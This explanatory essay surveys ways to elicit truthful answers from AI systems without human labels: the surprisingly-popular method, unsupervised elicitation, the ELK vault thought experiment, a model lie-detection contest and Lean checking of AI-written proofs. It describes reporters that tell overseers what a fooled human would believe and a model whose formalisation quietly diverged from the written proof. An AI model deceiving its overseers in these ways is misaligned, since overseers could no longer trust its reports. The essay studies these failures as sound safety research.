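A majority can be wrong even when a minority knows the answer. Dražen Prelec, who studies decision-making, proposed in 2004 that researchers ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. His scoring rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In 2017 he, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to choose a single answer for a group.

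One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is a large and famous city, so many people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. To illustrate the method, suppose that 65 per cent say yes and that people predict, on average, that 75 per cent will. Then 35 per cent say no, although people predicted only 25 per cent. The method selects "no", against the majority. Leaving out a separate reward for accurate predictions, Prelec's score for an answer is roughly

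log(actual share / predicted share),

which, with natural logarithms, is log(0.35 / 0.25) ≈ 0.34 for "no" and log(0.65 / 0.75) ≈ −0.14 for "yes".

To see why this can work, suppose everyone knows that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65 per cent would if it were not. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict a share between those two figures. The actual share must be one of the two, so if it is lower than the average prediction, it must be 65 per cent, which means Philadelphia is not the capital.

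This argument assumes that people answer sincerely, that the group is large enough for chance not to matter, and that people share a correct picture of how others would respond in each case. It also assumes that people say yes more often when the answer is yes. The same percentages could arise when a group is asked whether astronauts have landed on the Moon. If 35 per cent believe a rumour that they have not, and people expected only 25 per cent to believe it, the method again selects "no". It does so because people underestimated how far the rumour had spread, which is not evidence that the rumour is true.

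The method also fails when a whole group shares an error. In the example of the forged accusation against Nero, suppose that no historian suspects a forgery. Ninety per cent say that he started the fire, and they predict that 85 per cent will say so. The method selects "guilty" because that answer is more common than predicted. It can bring out what a few people know, but none of these historians knows about the forgery.

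### Coherence in place of labels

For AI systems, researchers have tried something more ambitious, which is to take the answers from the model and use no human verdicts at all. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers look for the set of labels that fits together best. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiment on persuasive wrong answers.) They start from a pretrained model, meaning a language model that has had no further training as an assistant. Each item is a claim to label "true" or "false", and a set of labels gets the score

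*U* = α × *P* − *I*.

*P* measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. *P* is the sum of these logarithms. *I* counts logical conflicts, such as labeling two different answers to the same sum as correct. α sets the balance between the two terms.

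A model might be asked to label four claims: 5 + 7 is 12, 5 + 7 is 13, 8 + 6 is 14 and 8 + 6 is 15. If it can predict each correct label from the other three with probability 0.9, then *P* = 4 × log 0.9 ≈ −0.42. Labelling all four "true" might be easier to predict, at 0.95 each, so that *P* ≈ −0.21. But that labelling contains two conflicts, so with α = 1 and each conflict counted once, it scores −2.21, compared with −0.42 for the correct labelling.

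Nobody can try every combination of labels for thousands of claims, so the program searches for a high-scoring one. It typically starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others, and repairs any conflicts. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, which helps it recover from a bad start.

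Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA and a set of school mathematics problems, these models did as well as models trained on the benchmarks' own labels. On a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they did better than models trained on labels from paid annotators. The researchers initially doubted these results, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and reran the program. One of them also replicated the findings with different code and a different model. In another test, a model correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which did about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It was better in conversation and on safety, but worse in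 mathematics and programming.

To find where the method fails, researchers invented a private taste for poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was better by that standard. The method did no better than guessing. This is to be expected, because it finds whatever concept makes the labels easiest for the model to predict, and nothing in the model linked good poems with the sun.

The same limitation matters for truth, since false claims can fit together too. If claims are labelled according to astrology, for example, those about Libras and Leos are easy to predict from one another. Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth on the grounds that more than one system of beliefs may be coherent. Wen and colleagues use coherence as a criterion without defending that theory, and they measured its success against labels withheld from the program.

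### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that the usual tests were too easy. Instead of the search just described, they tested a related method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. Other methods they tested included contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that gives a claim and its negation confident, opposite values.

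A pattern that tracks truth would pass this test, because exactly one of a claim and its negation is true. But a pattern that tracks the opinions of a character called Alice would also pass if she has an opinion on every question, because she believes exactly one of the two. Earlier research had found that the method can pick up a character's opinions. Canavan and colleagues tested more methods for the same fault. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and changed one at random, for example by adding exclamation marks or having a character agree with it. The methods did worse when the added feature was very noticeable to the model. Most methods sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the researchers asked in the prompt whether the statements were correct.

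A second difficulty is that real datasets are often lopsided. Nearly all the commands a program runs may be harmless, so the researchers trained the methods on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the commands were safe. Finally, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political statements about how society ought to be. They wanted the methods to give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions, and middling scores to the political statements.

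No method did reliably well on any of these tests. Combining methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only somewhat. The models were small by 2026 standards (Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters). Larger ones might do better, but they could also be better at detecting what Alice believes.

Even a perfect result on the political statements would not show whether a statement has no true answer or has one that nobody can find. A score of 0.5 is right for the claim that the jar held an even number of beans, which has a definite answer that nobody can find. The researchers also want a score of 0.5 for a claim that may have no answer.

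### A reporter that translates and a reporter that guesses

The diamond in the vault comes from a thought experiment about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes the version that Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center worked on. An AI system controls a vault in ways its owners no longer understand, and they can see the diamond only through a camera. They attach a second output, the "reporter", and train it to answer questions using the information inside the system. This training requires people to label examples, and those people rely on the camera.

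A reporter trained this way could be a direct translator, which reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts and reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
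| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | Safe | Gone | Safe |

If 5 of 1,000 training examples involve an undetected trick, the translator matches 995 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the owners leave out every example in which anyone was fooled, both match every label, so the labels still don't favour the translator.

Christiano and his colleagues considered about a dozen remedies, none of which fully satisfied them. A skilled operator could play tricks on purpose and label them correctly, which would count against a reporter that imitates ordinary viewers. But a reporter that predicts what the operator would believe would still match her labels. They also considered favouring simpler reporters, since the system has already located the diamond and simulating a human mind seems harder. If the system represents the world atom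 by atom, though, translating "the diamond" could be more complicated than simulating a mind. Another remedy was to change how the system works inside and check whether the reporter's answers suffer, as one might catch a fake interpreter of Chinese by playing her a recording in Japanese.

In this example the direct translator is plainly the honest reporter. It is less clear what an honest answer is in general, and Christiano says he doesn't think anyone has a precise definition. He does think everyone can see how an honest answer differs from an imitation of what a human would say, because humans can be mistaken or manipulated. His example is a system that reports that nobody entered a data centre when somebody had gone in and altered the surveillance records.

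A critic replied that "nobody entered" might reasonably mean that nobody *unauthorised* entered, so a translation can be hard to distinguish from an error. That is a fair point about the sentence, but once people agree on what they mean by it, the equivalence schema specifies when it is true. "What the system knows" still needs a definition.

Researchers who study lying by AI systems have had to choose a standard for judging statements. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection contest whose organisers defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief. To identify a belief, the organisers asked a model the same question several times without pressuring it to lie, and counted a consistent answer as its belief. If the model later contradicted that answer, they counted the statement as a lie. Under this definition, a model that consistently says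 that broken mirrors bring bad luck would be lying if it then denied it, even though the denial would be true.

EleutherAI's entry used a small model to judge much larger ones. The judge answered each question from its own knowledge and then looked for false statements in the larger model's reply. On the contest's validation data, the version without access to the larger model's internal activity gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply about 93 per cent of the time. That result is impressive, but the judge was mostly checking facts it already knew. EleutherAI says it is unclear how a weaker judge could help when the system's conclusions are new or depend on weighing evidence. Methods that look at internal activity also have problems, as all five simple linear detectors the group tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar set of examples.

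### Defining truth-seeking by its failures

If people can recognise a wrong answer without a general definition of an honest one, perhaps they can also recognise bad reasoning without a general definition of good reasoning. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from a research fellowship, describes an imaginary chatbot in 1543 that has learned from church texts. Someone asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it answers no because it believes the Pope, it is honest but not truth-seeking. Truth-seeking here means being able to challenge one's own beliefs by reasoning.

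Some challenges to a belief are misguided, so it is tempting to add that the changes should lead towards the truth. The report avoids this, because it finds the usual definitions of truth hard to apply in training, and lists seven failures instead:

- hiding confusion about concepts behind technical detail;
- trying too hard to be acceptable;
- repeating common wisdom;
- confirmation bias;
- giving way, while reasoning, to what the user already thinks;
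- holding inconsistent beliefs;
- writing so vaguely that nothing could count against the claim.

Researchers can measure confirmation bias without knowing the correct answers. A reasoner who follows the rules of probability cannot predict which way her beliefs will move. If she starts out 70 per cent confident on many questions, her average confidence after thinking them over should still be 70 per cent, even though it rises on some and falls on others. If the average regularly rises to 80 per cent, she is favouring what she already believed. But a model whose beliefs never changed would pass this test, even if they were wrong.

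The researchers used a model as judge, with a form of debate, to measure hidden confusion, acceptability and common wisdom. Its scores correlated with those of human annotators at 0.595. To measure inconsistency, they extended Wen and colleagues' mutual predictability from true-or-false labels to written answers. The results correlated well with models' rankings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). But those rankings come from users' preferences, and training on preferences from that website helped make wrong answers more persuasive in the 2024 experiment. The measure of vagueness did not work, which left six usable measures. The report presents these as preliminary.

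If the measures all reflected a single underlying ability, training a model on one should improve its results on the others, but about half the time it had no effect or made them worse. None of the training that the researchers compared in this way made forecasts more accurate when checked against real outcomes. Training directly on the Brier score, where lower is better, did improve forecasts. Before that training, the models scored between 0.20 and 0.27, while a crowd of people scored 0.15 and always answering "50 per cent" gives 0.25. Another successful technique rewarded a model for mentioning the considerations in a human-written text, without penalizing it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. It made models better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at judging them.

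The list of seven failures is useful for finding faults, but it cannot define truth, and the report does not present it as a definition. The judge in the Nero example may have committed none of the seven failures and was still fooled by the forged accusation.

### Checked and unchecked proofs

Mathematics is the field where AI systems can most easily produce more work than present judges can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

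The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). A tired referee can miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but a computer checking a complete formal version would catch it.

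About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean version. The success of the checked proofs is weak evidence about these, because a proof with a gap is harder to translate into Lean and so more likely to stay unchecked. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how far to trust the results.

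A Lean check does not depend on anyone finding the argument convincing. It does depend on the formal version matching what the mathematicians wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the two can differ. They gave a model the correct claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1,

with a faulty proof that factorised the left-hand side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and this product is −1, so the factorisation is wrong. Asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and the computer accepted the result. The claim was now proved, but the written proof was as wrong as before.

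Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a separate release, OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

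Mathematicians must also check that the formal *statement* means what they think it means. Someone who set out to prove that there are infinitely many primes, but typed a statement that there is a prime greater than 100, would get a valid proof of the wrong claim. Using Lean therefore still requires human judges, but comparing two statements is usually far less work for them than checking a long proof.

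Without a formal version, checking a long proof is still a large job. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.
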